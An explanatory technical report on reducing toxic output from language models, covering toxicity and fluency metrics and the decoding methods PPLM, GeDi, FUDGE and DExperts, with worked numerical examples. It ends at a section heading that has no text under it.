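# Controlled decoding and training-time methods for reducing toxic output from language models

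## What does detoxifying a language model mean, and how is it measured?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. That writing includes insults, slurs and threats, and the model can reproduce them, sometimes after an ordinary opening. Detoxification is the attempt to make this happen less often. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) states the usual goal, which is to reduce the expected toxicity of generated text while preserving its fluency and usefulness. Evaluating detoxification therefore requires measuring both toxicity and quality, and quality is at least as hard to measure.

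### How a model picks the next word

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that defaults to 1. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next position.

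Suppose the prompt is "My new neighbour is a complete" and, to keep the arithmetic small, the vocabulary holds only four tokens.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | T = 1, after top-p with p = 0.9 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 3 | 0.644 | 0.665 | 0.865 |
| professional | 2 | 0.237 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| idiot | 1 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.016 |
| sandwich | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.002 |

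A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. It drops the unlikely tokens because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, and together they are probable enough to make a text incoherent. In the example, "stranger" and "professional" have a combined probability of only 0.881, which is below p, so the nucleus also includes "idiot" but not "sandwich".

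So nucleus sampling removes the nonsense but keeps the insult, which becomes slightly more probable than before. At temperature 0.5, however, the top two tokens have a combined probability of 0.982, so the same cutoff would exclude "idiot". Sampling settings alone can therefore change a model's measured toxicity.

### What counts as toxic

Most work in this field takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a service for scoring online comments that will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of the conversation. By this definition, "Only a moron would trust your figures" is toxic, but "Your figures are out of date" is not, even if it is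 unwelcome. Perspective also scores narrower attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, but detoxification research mostly reports the general toxicity score.

The definition depends on how a reader reacts, and readers differ. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's ratings varied with their own experience of harassment, whether they belonged to a frequently targeted group, and their attitude to filtering online speech. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that the definition also leaves out harmful stereotypes and biases that show up only across many samples, so a model can pass every test described below and still write about nurses as women and engineers as men.

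A Perspective score gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. Welbl and colleagues explain that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more severe. A mild remark containing a swearword might score 0.95, while a politely worded threat might score 0.4. Researchers conventionally call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher, the point at which the classifier rates it more likely toxic than not.

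### Why harmless prompts lead to toxic text

Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that even unrealistic continuations therefore receive some probability, and the same is true of offensive ones. How much they receive depends on what the model has learned. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most early detoxification experiments, learned from text containing a fair amount of abuse. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored its training corpus with Perspective and found that 4.3% of the documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher.

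Sampling repeatedly makes a toxic output more likely to appear. In the neighbour example, a single draw produces "idiot" 9% of the time, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 25 independent draws is 1 − 0.91²⁵, or about 90%. Real models behave similarly, even without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues estimated that the most toxic of 100 unprompted GPT-2 texts would score 0.65 on average.

Even harmless-looking prompts can lead a model to produce toxic text. The same researchers found 327 prompts from which every model they tested, including the detoxified versions, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". Training data does not fully explain toxic output. CTRL, a model that takes a code specifying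 the kind of text to write, still produced toxic continuations for 44% of harmless prompts when given the code for Wikipedia-style text.

### Where one can intervene

Developers can reduce toxic output from the base model, meaning the model before any detoxification, at four main stages. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns from. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and preference training change the weights, the learned numbers the model uses to compute its logits. Controlled decoding leaves the weights unchanged and alters the next-token probabilities during generation. Classifier rejection scores the finished output with a toxicity classifier and discards or replaces it if the score is too high.

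In the neighbour example, training would teach the model to give "idiot" a lower logit, controlled decoding would lower that logit from outside the model, and rejection would let the model generate the sentence and then discard it. This report groups data filtering and changes to the weights as training-time methods because both happen before anyone uses the model. A few techniques don't fit neatly into this scheme. PPLM, an early decoding method, alters the model's internal activations, and Saglam and Kalogerias alter the numerical representation of the prompt, both without changing the weights.

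### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Since 2020, researchers have usually compared these interventions on a test built by Gehman and colleagues. They started from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split it into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a plain random sample would contain too few toxic sentences. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. After some cleaning, this left 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

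Half of the sampled sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22% of the prompts are toxic. The published counts imply that at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, more than a third, are openings that a human writer completed as a toxic sentence. The non-toxic prompts are harmless on their own, but they are not a sample of everyday requests, so a model's failure rate on them does not measure its failure rate in ordinary use.

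For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, at temperature 1 and with p = 0.9 in the original set-up. Perspective scores each continuation. Two numbers summarise the result:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among a prompt's continuations, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

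For example, a prompt might have five continuations instead of 25, with invented toxicity scores of 0.08, 0.12, 0.31, 0.62 and 0.05. The maximum is 0.62, so the prompt contributes 0.62 to expected maximum toxicity. Because 0.62 is above 0.5, the prompt contributes 1 to toxicity probability. Neither metric uses the mean score, 0.236. If a second prompt had a maximum of 0.30, it would contribute 0.30 and 0, and averaging over the two prompts would give an expected maximum toxicity of 0.46 and a toxicity probability of 0.5.

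The smallest version of GPT-2 scored 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones. If every prompt carried the same risk, a score of 0.48 would mean that roughly one continuation in 38 was toxic, not half of them. The metrics deliberately measure the worst of many attempts, and there is a reasonable case for that. *GLaM* (2021), which evaluated a large language model with the same prompts, argues that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for an application, and an average score would barely reflect such a rate.

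The first metric measures the classifier's confidence that the worst output is toxic at all, since that is what a Perspective score represents. Gehman and colleagues go a little too far in calling it a measure of how toxic the worst output is.

Welbl and colleagues observed that the 20-token limit often leaves too little context to judge a sample, and that it can cut off a word so that the remaining part looks like a vulgar one. Results were similar overall when they used longer samples and dropped incomplete sentences, which suggests that the limit adds noise more than systematic error.

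Numbers from different papers are harder to compare. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts and kept the 25 continuations per prompt. Saglam and Kalogerias, who tested Llama 3.1-8B and other newer models as well as GPT-2 Large, drew 3 continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1. With the uniform one-in-38 risk, drawing 3 continuations instead of 25 would lower the toxicity probability from about 0.48 to about 0.08, before accounting for temperature.

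The scorer also changes over time, as *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) documented, so old and new scores are not comparable. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 for unmodified GPT-2 Large, where Liu and colleagues had measured 0.527, but its figures for several detoxification methods match the 2021 figures to three decimal places. One of these methods is DAPT, further training on text selected for low toxicity. Its score of 0.428 is higher than the unmodified model's 0.385, so DAPT appears to make the model more toxic, most likely because the table combines scores from different years. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this problem by re-running and re-scoring every method they compared.

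### Fluency and variety

A model that produced only blank lines would score perfectly on toxicity, so papers report text quality alongside it. The standard measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a reference language model. For a text of m tokens t₁ … tₘ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

If the reference model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as if each token were one of four equally likely options.

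Papers use this formula in two different ways. The appendix to *RealToxicityPrompts* reports the detoxified model's own perplexity on held-out web text, which rose 3%, from 18.04 for GPT-2 to 18.57 after DAPT. Liu and colleagues instead used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to score the text that each method generated. Perplexity on that measure rose 23%, from 25.45 for GPT-2 Large to 31.21 after DAPT, and reached 60.03 with the decoding method GeDi. The two experiments used different sizes of GPT-2, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a claim that "perplexity barely changed" is hard to interpret without knowing which text was scored and by which model.

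Bad writing can have low perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human text under GPT-2 Large. Text generated by always choosing the most likely token had a perplexity of only 1.50, but 73.66% of the passages were stuck in repetition. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took good Wikipedia sentences and repeated the last five tokens of each twelve times, which lowered average perplexity from 412 to 8.

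They also found that values vary widely for texts under 25 tokens, and that deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. Continuations in the toxicity test are at most 20 tokens long and often stop mid-sentence, so their values are unreliable. Every method in a comparison faces the same conditions, so large gaps between methods are probably still meaningful, but small ones may not be.

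Perplexity scores for steered text need particular care. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), which altered models' internal activations, found that perplexity did not track the coherence of the resulting text. It too attributed the mismatch to repetition.

The usual safeguard is to measure variety. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, divided the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of words generated. "Very good, very good indeed" has five words, with three distinct words and three distinct word pairs, so its distinct-1 and distinct-2 are both 0.6. Liu and colleagues computed the measure over all 25 continuations of a prompt, so a model that gives the same safe answer every time scores low.

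The 2025 results table shows why perplexity and diversity should be considered together. FUDGE, another decoding method, has a perplexity of 12.97, about half that of unmodified GPT-2, and looks like the most fluent entry by far. But it also has the lowest diversity scores (distinct-2 and distinct-3) in the table. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on a different kind of text generator, marks its low-diversity results and excludes them when highlighting the best perplexity.

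Distinct n-gram scores can't detect nonsense, since a random string of words would score close to 1. They also measure variety in wording, not meaning. Li and colleagues give the example of "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which mean the same thing but would still count as diverse replies. Even together, perplexity and diversity don't show whether a continuation is relevant to its prompt. Liu and colleagues assessed this by asking human raters which of two continuations was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical.

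## How do PPLM and GeDi steer generation with a toxicity classifier?

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) and GeDi (generative discriminator) are two early controlled decoding methods. Both pair the base model with a smaller model that estimates whether a text is toxic. PPLM uses this estimate to adjust the base model's internal activations, while GeDi uses it to adjust the next-token probabilities directly.

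### From Bayes' rule to the next token

A language model assigns a probability p(x) to every text x. A developer who wants non-toxic output needs a different distribution, p(x | a), which covers only texts with the attribute a, here "non-toxic". Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The base model supplies the first factor and a classifier supplies the second, so a text scores well only if it is both plausible and probably non-toxic.

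It is easy to score a text this way but hard to sample one from the resulting distribution. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an article by PPLM's developers, describes the obvious approach, which is to keep generating texts until the classifier accepts one. For a rare attribute, such as being about politics, this could take exponentially long. This is less of a problem for detoxification because non-toxic text is common, except after prompts that almost always lead to abuse.

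The alternative is to apply the rule at each token:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far + next token)

This is exact if the last factor is the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic, averaged over all the ways the base model might continue. For example, after the prompt "My new neighbour is a complete", the base model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.087. If only 5% of the texts continuing with "idiot" end up non-toxic, compared with 95% of the others, the new probability of "idiot" is 0.087 × 0.05 / (0.087 × 0.05 + 0.913 × 0.95), or about 0.005.

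Computing that average exactly is infeasible because there are too many possible continuations, so PPLM and GeDi both approximate it by classifying the partial text.

### How PPLM changes the activations

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) applied PPLM to GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million weights. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Each layer also stores two more lists per token, a key and a value, which the model uses at later positions to take the earlier text into account. Changing the stored keys and values therefore changes how the model continues, even though the prompt stays the same.

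PPLM's classifier is tiny. It averages the hidden states over the text and applies a single layer of weights, about a thousand per class. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues trained it on the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public dataset of labelled comments. To choose each new token, PPLM then does the following:

1. It runs the base model to get the usual next-token probabilities.
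2. It extends the text by one provisional token and has the classifier score the result. This token is a blend of the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability, because a randomly drawn token would make the next step impossible.
3. It computes the gradient of the log-probability of "non-toxic" with respect to the stored keys and values. The gradient shows how a small change in each stored number would affect the classifier's score.
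4. It moves the stored numbers a small distance in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the procedure from step 2. Dathathri and colleagues used between 3 and 10 such updates, and 10 for detoxification.
5. It runs the base model with the changed activations, mixes the resulting probabilities with the original ones, and draws the actual token.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

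Here H is the stored keys and values, and ΔH is the total change to them, which starts at zero. The gradient is g, its length is ‖g‖, and α is the step size. The detoxification experiment used α = 0.02 and γ = 1. With γ = 1, dividing by the length leaves only the gradient's direction, so every update moves each layer's activations by the same distance, regardless of how toxic the text is.

### Keeping the text fluent

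If PPLM optimized only the classifier's score, it would soon produce high-scoring nonsense. Uber's example is a model steered towards positive sentiment that writes "great great great great great". Too large a step has a similar effect. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the prompt "The potato" towards science with a step size of α = 0.1, the model repeated "experiment" until the end of the passage.

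PPLM has two safeguards against this. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and original next-token probabilities. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. PPLM includes this penalty, with a weight of 0.01, when it computes the gradient, so each update balances the classifier's score against closeness to the original model.

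The second safeguard is the mixing in step 5. If p is a token's original probability and p̃ its probability after the updates, PPLM samples from

p̃^0.9 · p^0.1 / β

where β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The exponents are the ones from the detoxification experiment. Suppose the updates have raised a meaningless word fragment from one in a million to 50%, while the other tokens have kept their relative proportions. Mixing brings the fragment back down to about 20%. By contrast, if the updates have lowered "idiot" from 8.7% to 1%, mixing raises it only to about 1.2%. The mixing therefore acts mostly against tokens that the original model considered nearly impossible, and largely preserves the detoxification.

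PPLM can also generate several complete texts, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one with the best classifier score. Dathathri and colleagues tested this selection step and the activation changes separately and together on positive and negative sentiment. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of unmodified GPT-2 texts. This rose to 41.5% when picking the best of ten, 39.6% when changing the activations, and 73.7% when doing both. Selection alone can therefore match changing the activations when the wanted attribute is already fairly common.

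Steering alone also lowered the judges' fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, although perplexity hardly changed (42.1 before, 41.8 after). With selection added, fluency rose to 3.29.

The same experiment included a more literal version of Bayes' rule, which multiplied each candidate token's probability by the classifier's probability for the text including that token. Only 18.9% of its texts had the intended sentiment, no better than unmodified GPT-2. This is probably because the classifier averages over the whole text, so one extra word barely changes the average and every candidate gets nearly the same score. Dathathri and colleagues concluded from this and a similar result on topics that changing the activations works better than reweighting the output. GeDi's results suggest that the problem was this particular form of reweighting.

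### Testing PPLM on toxicity

Dathathri and colleagues tested detoxification on 13 prompts. Ten were adversarial triggers, odd strings of tokens that an attack program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The other three were single words, each naming an ethnic or religious group. For each prompt, four volunteers labelled 50 texts from GPT-2 and 50 from PPLM as toxic or not. In this test, PPLM generated one text at a time without selecting the best of several, so the results reflect steering alone.

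| Prompts | Toxic texts from GPT-2 | Toxic texts from PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The drop in toxicity on adversarial triggers is very large, and it appeared for all ten of them. On the ordinary words, none of the three differences was statistically significant (p = 0.23, 0.07 and 0.36). In total, toxic texts fell from 15 out of 150 to 10 out of 150, which could easily be chance. The results therefore support the paper's statement that the method "works well on both natural prompts and adversarial triggers" only for the adversarial triggers.

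The result on triggers also has a possible explanation largely unrelated to toxicity. An attack program tunes a trigger precisely to the model's normal activations, so almost any change to them might weaken the trigger. Comparing PPLM with random changes of the same size would have shown how much the toxicity classifier contributed.

Later work provides better evidence on ordinary prompts. In a table by Welbl and colleagues, GPT-2 with PPLM has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.32 and a toxicity probability of 0.17 on the non-toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts. The smallest unmodified GPT-2 scores 0.51 and 0.48. Welbl and colleagues also applied PPLM to their own model of 1.4 billion weights, which scored 0.37 and 0.25. The classifier they trained for it had an F1 score of only 0.78 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1).

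### Why PPLM is slow

Ordinary generation needs one forward pass per token, which runs through the network from input to output. The model reuses stored keys and values instead of recomputing them for the earlier text. To get a gradient, PPLM also needs a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how each stored number affected the classifier's score. Ten updates require ten forward and ten backward passes before PPLM can choose a single token.

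Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, estimate that PPLM's toxicity steering adds about 20 times the base model's computation at the first token. The factor grows with each new token because PPLM updates the keys and values of the entire text so far. For 256-token texts on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), they measured an average of 3.116 seconds per token with PPLM and 0.060 without it, or about 13 minutes per text instead of 15 seconds.

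*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) reports a much smaller slowdown on GPT-2 Large, by a factor of 7.7. Differences in text length or in the number of updates could account for much of the gap. Even a slowdown of that size is a problem for large evaluations. Welbl and colleagues tested their other methods on 100,000 prompts, but their computing budget limited PPLM to 10,000. *Leashing the Inner Demons* also found that PPLM made the text more repetitive.

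*CausalDetox* (2026) also intervenes on activations during generation, but it slows generation much less than PPLM does. It took 2.72 seconds per input, compared with 1.35 for its base model, and the paper attributes the extra time to additional forward passes. PPLM takes much longer because it recomputes the change to the activations for every token, using repeated forward and backward passes.

### How GeDi scores every candidate token

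GeDi goes back to reweighting the output, which raises a different computational problem. An ordinary classifier would have to run on the text once for each candidate next token, and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Krause and colleagues avoided this by using a second language model as the classifier.

GeDi's guide model is GPT-2 medium, trained further on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, with the control code "dirty" before each toxic comment and "clean" before each non-toxic one. This makes it a class-conditional language model, which predicts the next token differently depending on the code. During generation, GeDi runs the guide model twice on the same text, once under each code. Each pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two passes are enough to compare all the tokens under both codes.

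Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 0.02 under "clean" and 0.08 under "dirty". If the two classes are equally likely beforehand (equal priors), Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is non-toxic once "idiot" is added:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2

This is the posterior, the classifier's estimate after taking the new token into account. GeDi computes it for every candidate and then combines it with the base model's probability:

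new probability ∝ base probability × posterior^ω

The exponent ω sets the steering strength. Under Bayes' rule it would be 1, but Krause and colleagues used 30 to detoxify GPT-2. The table shows the formula applied to the neighbour example, with invented probabilities for the guide model and the same four-token vocabulary as before.

| Next token | Base model | Guide, "clean" | Guide, "dirty" | Posterior | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 30 |
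|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 0.644 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| professional | 0.237 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.518 | 0.251 | 0.291 |
| idiot | 0.087 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.200 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| sandwich | 0.032 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.500 | 0.033 | 0.014 |

With ω = 1, "idiot" becomes less likely but still appears about once in 28 draws. With ω = 30, it practically disappears. The large exponent also magnifies differences unrelated to toxicity. "Sandwich" is equally likely under both codes, yet it loses more than half its probability because the other two harmless words have slightly higher posteriors.

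Comparing two codes also reduces the influence of the guide model's own writing style. A model trained on online comments tends to write like an online commenter under either code, but whatever the two predictions share cancels out when GeDi compares them. Krause and colleagues demonstrated this with a guide trained on film reviews to control sentiment. Judges thought 61% of its continuations of book passages resembled film reviews when it wrote them itself, compared with fewer than 5% when it only guided GPT-2 XL.

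### Length normalization and the token filter

After the first token, the posterior depends on the whole text so far. Let P(x | clean) be the product of the probabilities that the guide gives to all t tokens under "clean", and P(x | dirty) the same under "dirty". GeDi computes

posterior = P(x | clean)^(1/t) / [ P(x | clean)^(1/t) + P(x | dirty)^(1/t) ]

The exponent 1/t normalizes for length. Without it, small differences multiply as the text grows until the posterior is close to 0 or 1 for every candidate, which makes the comparison useless.

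For example, suppose each of the first 19 tokens was 1.5 times as likely under "clean" as under "dirty". The combined ratio is about 2,200 to 1 in favour of "clean". If the next candidate is "idiot", again with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, its posterior without normalization is 0.998, compared with 0.9995 for a neutral candidate. Even with ω = 30, "idiot" loses only about 4% of its probability relative to the neutral word. With normalization, the posteriors are 0.578 and 0.595, and "idiot" loses about 58% at the same ω.

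That is a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than at the first token, where the same 0.02 and 0.08 practically eliminated the word. Each token affects the posterior less as the text gets longer, which may be one reason GeDi needs such large exponents.

GeDi also filters out some candidates entirely. It ranks the tokens by posterior, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability after reweighting reaches 1 − ρ, and removes the rest. For detoxification ρ was 0.8, so the filter may stop once it has kept 20% of the probability. In the table, "professional" has the highest posterior and a probability of 0.291, so it meets the threshold alone. The filter would remove both the insult and "stranger", which is harmless and by far the most natural word.

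With a real vocabulary, GeDi usually has more options than in this example, but the example shows how it can push a text away from its most natural wording. This may have contributed to the high perplexity Liu and colleagues measured for GeDi.

Krause and colleagues tested the exponent and the filter separately, adjusting the settings to keep perplexity about the same. An automatic classifier rated 8% of texts toxic with both mechanisms, 13% with the exponent alone and 24% with the filter alone. They also tried guiding generation with a conventional classifier small enough to score every candidate separately. This was slightly slower than GeDi, and 18% of the texts were rated toxic. The guide and the automatic classifier were both trained on Jigsaw's toxic comment data, so these percentages may make GeDi look somewhat better than it is, but the ranking is still informative.

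### GeDi's results

For their human evaluation, Krause and colleagues looked for prompts that seem harmless but often lead to toxic text. They started with prompts that Perspective scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and that a second classifier also rated non-toxic, had GPT-2 XL continue each one 32 times, and kept the 100 prompts whose continuations were most toxic on average. Three people judged each text, and the majority decided whether it was toxic.

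The evaluation covered top-p sampling and greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Fluency ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Method | Toxic, top-p | Fluency, top-p | Toxic, greedy | Fluency, greedy | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 49% | 4.10 | 60% | 4.32 | 0.060 |
| With PPLM | 30% | 4.19 | 28% | 4.41 | 3.116 |
| With GeDi | 16% | 4.07 | 27% | 4.47 | 0.095 |

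GeDi cut toxicity by more than half under both top-p sampling and greedy decoding, without a noticeable loss of fluency. It beat PPLM with top-p sampling (p-value = 0.02), but the two were nearly tied with greedy decoding. Krause and colleagues ran PPLM themselves and chose its step size from three values, so a more thorough search might have narrowed the gap.

PPLM and GeDi were also tested automatically on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 10 continuations per prompt. On non-toxic prompts, the share with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25% for GPT-2 XL to 15% with PPLM and 4% with GeDi. Steering helped much less on toxic prompts, where the share fell only from 98% to 94% with PPLM and 89% with GeDi.

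The figure for PPLM on toxic prompts is far from the 49% that Welbl and colleagues report for PPLM on GPT-2. Results for the unmodified models differ too, since the smallest GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 88% on such prompts even with 25 continuations. Model size and decoding settings may explain part of this. Neither number alone describes how well PPLM handles toxic prompts.

GeDi's speed advantage is easier to establish. It took 0.095 seconds per token, about 33 times as fast as PPLM, which supports the claim of "more than 30×". The comparison assumes ten PPLM updates per token, and fewer updates would reduce the difference. GPT-2 XL took about 1.6 times as long per token with GeDi as without it. Because the guide model's computation doesn't depend on the size of the base model, the relative slowdown would be smaller for a larger base model.

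GeDi also needs less access to the base model. PPLM requires the model's activations and gradients, which commercial providers do not usually expose, while GeDi needs only next-token probabilities. Krause and colleagues used a guide with 345 million weights to steer GPT-3, which has 175 billion, through OpenAI's public interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so they ignored all others and raised ω to 90. Under greedy decoding, the share of texts that judges considered toxic fell from 57% to 21%.

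The guide and the base model must divide text into the same tokens, or their probabilities cannot be matched up, as Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in an earlier version of *GeDi*. That version also trained the guide partly as a classifier, instead of only as a language model, but this did not reduce toxicity further. On a scale from 1 to 3, judges gave unmodified GPT-2 XL an average toxicity rating of 1.45, compared with 1.17 for GeDi with the extra training and 1.13 without it. The 2021 version dropped the extra training.

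### FUDGE and the finished text

GeDi estimates whether the text so far is toxic, but the exact token-by-token rule requires the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic. The two can differ considerably. For example, "People like you should all be" contains no offensive word, yet many of its likely endings are abusive. *FUDGE* (2021) addresses this with a "future discriminator", a classifier trained on prefixes to predict the attribute of the completed text. If a full training sentence is toxic, its first three words also count as a toxic example, even if they look harmless. During generation, the classifier's estimate for each candidate token is multiplied by the base model's probability, as in Bayes' rule. The classifier must again score candidates one by one, though an implementation can limit this work by considering only the most likely tokens. Its estimates will also be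 wrong for a base model that tends to finish sentences differently from the people who wrote the training texts.

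## How do DExperts and reward-guided decoding reweight the next token?

DExperts (short for decoding-time experts) also steers the base model with smaller language models, but it combines their logits directly with the base model's instead of first estimating whether the text is toxic, as GeDi does. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a toxicity scorer, and it reduces computation by scoring only the most likely tokens and reusing earlier results.

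### The DExperts rule

DExperts combines the base model with two guide models. The expert is a language model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is one they fine-tuned on toxic comments. All three models compute their logits from the same text so far, and DExperts draws the next token from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the steering strength. Setting α = 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for detoxification.

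Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the rule can also take this form:

new probability ∝ P · (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

DExperts is a product of experts, a way of combining models by multiplying their probabilities. A token gets a high probability only if it is likely under both the base model and the expert, and unlikely under the anti-expert.

Suppose the prompt is "Everyone says the new manager is" and the vocabulary holds three tokens, with invented logits and α = 2.

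| Next token | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | z + 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| friendly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| young | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The anti-expert's logit for "stupid" is 1.5 higher than the expert's. Subtracting twice that gap lowers the base logit by 3, so "stupid" goes from the most likely word to the least likely.

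DExperts compares the two guides' predictions for the next token only, whereas GeDi's posterior covers the whole text so far. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.02 under the expert and 0.08 under the anti-expert, the ratio is 1/4. With α = 2, the word's probability relative to a neutral word falls by about 94% at any position in the text. In the earlier GeDi example, with the same two probabilities, the reduction was only 58% at the twentieth token. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues got better results by combining the models' predictions directly than GeDi gets by turning them into class probabilities.

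### Why the difference matters more than the expert

Generating text with the non-toxic expert alone is simpler, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments it reduced toxicity much less than combining the expert with the base model and an anti-expert. On non-toxic prompts, the expert alone, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large sampled at temperature 1, lowered toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.464 and raised perplexity from 25.45 to 40.61. The combination lowered toxicity probability to 0.128, with a perplexity of 32.41.

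The expert has learned both to avoid abuse and to write like an online commenter. The anti-expert has learned the same style, so subtracting its logits from the expert's cancels most of the style's effect, as comparing the two control codes does in GeDi.

The expert's probabilities alone are also not very informative. In the example, the expert gives "stupid" a probability of 0.26, which is unremarkable except in comparison with the anti-expert's 0.69. Adding only the expert's logits (z + 2z⁺) would leave "stupid" at 0.31.

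Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered sentiment with models fine-tuned on film reviews. For prompts that normally lead to negative text, the positive expert alone produced positive continuations 43.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DExperts. But it tended to make every text about films, and its perplexity was higher, at 64.3 compared with 45.8.

Because the guides are language models, the difference between their predictions can also depend on context. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the next word might be "her" or "his". Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words wouldn't block either. The toxic model gives "her" more weight because that word often leads to a description of violence, and this is enough for DExperts to lower the word's probability.

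### Cutting the base model's nucleus first

DExperts first uses the nucleus sampling cutoff (p = 0.9) to filter tokens by the base model's probabilities. It then adds the experts' logits to reweight the remaining tokens, and samples from them. In the three-token example, all three tokens remain because the top two have a combined probability of only 0.81.

The order matters because the ratio P⁺ / P⁻ is least reliable for tokens that seldom appear in the guide models' training data. Suppose a stray word fragment has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. The ratio is 100, and α = 2 squares it to 10,000. The fragment's weight becomes 1, twice that of an ordinary word with a base probability of 0.5 and a ratio of 1. Truncating to the nucleus before reweighting removes the fragment.

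DExperts is limited to tokens that already have a high probability under the base model. If every token in the nucleus leads towards abuse, no value of α will produce a polite alternative.

### How much data the experts need

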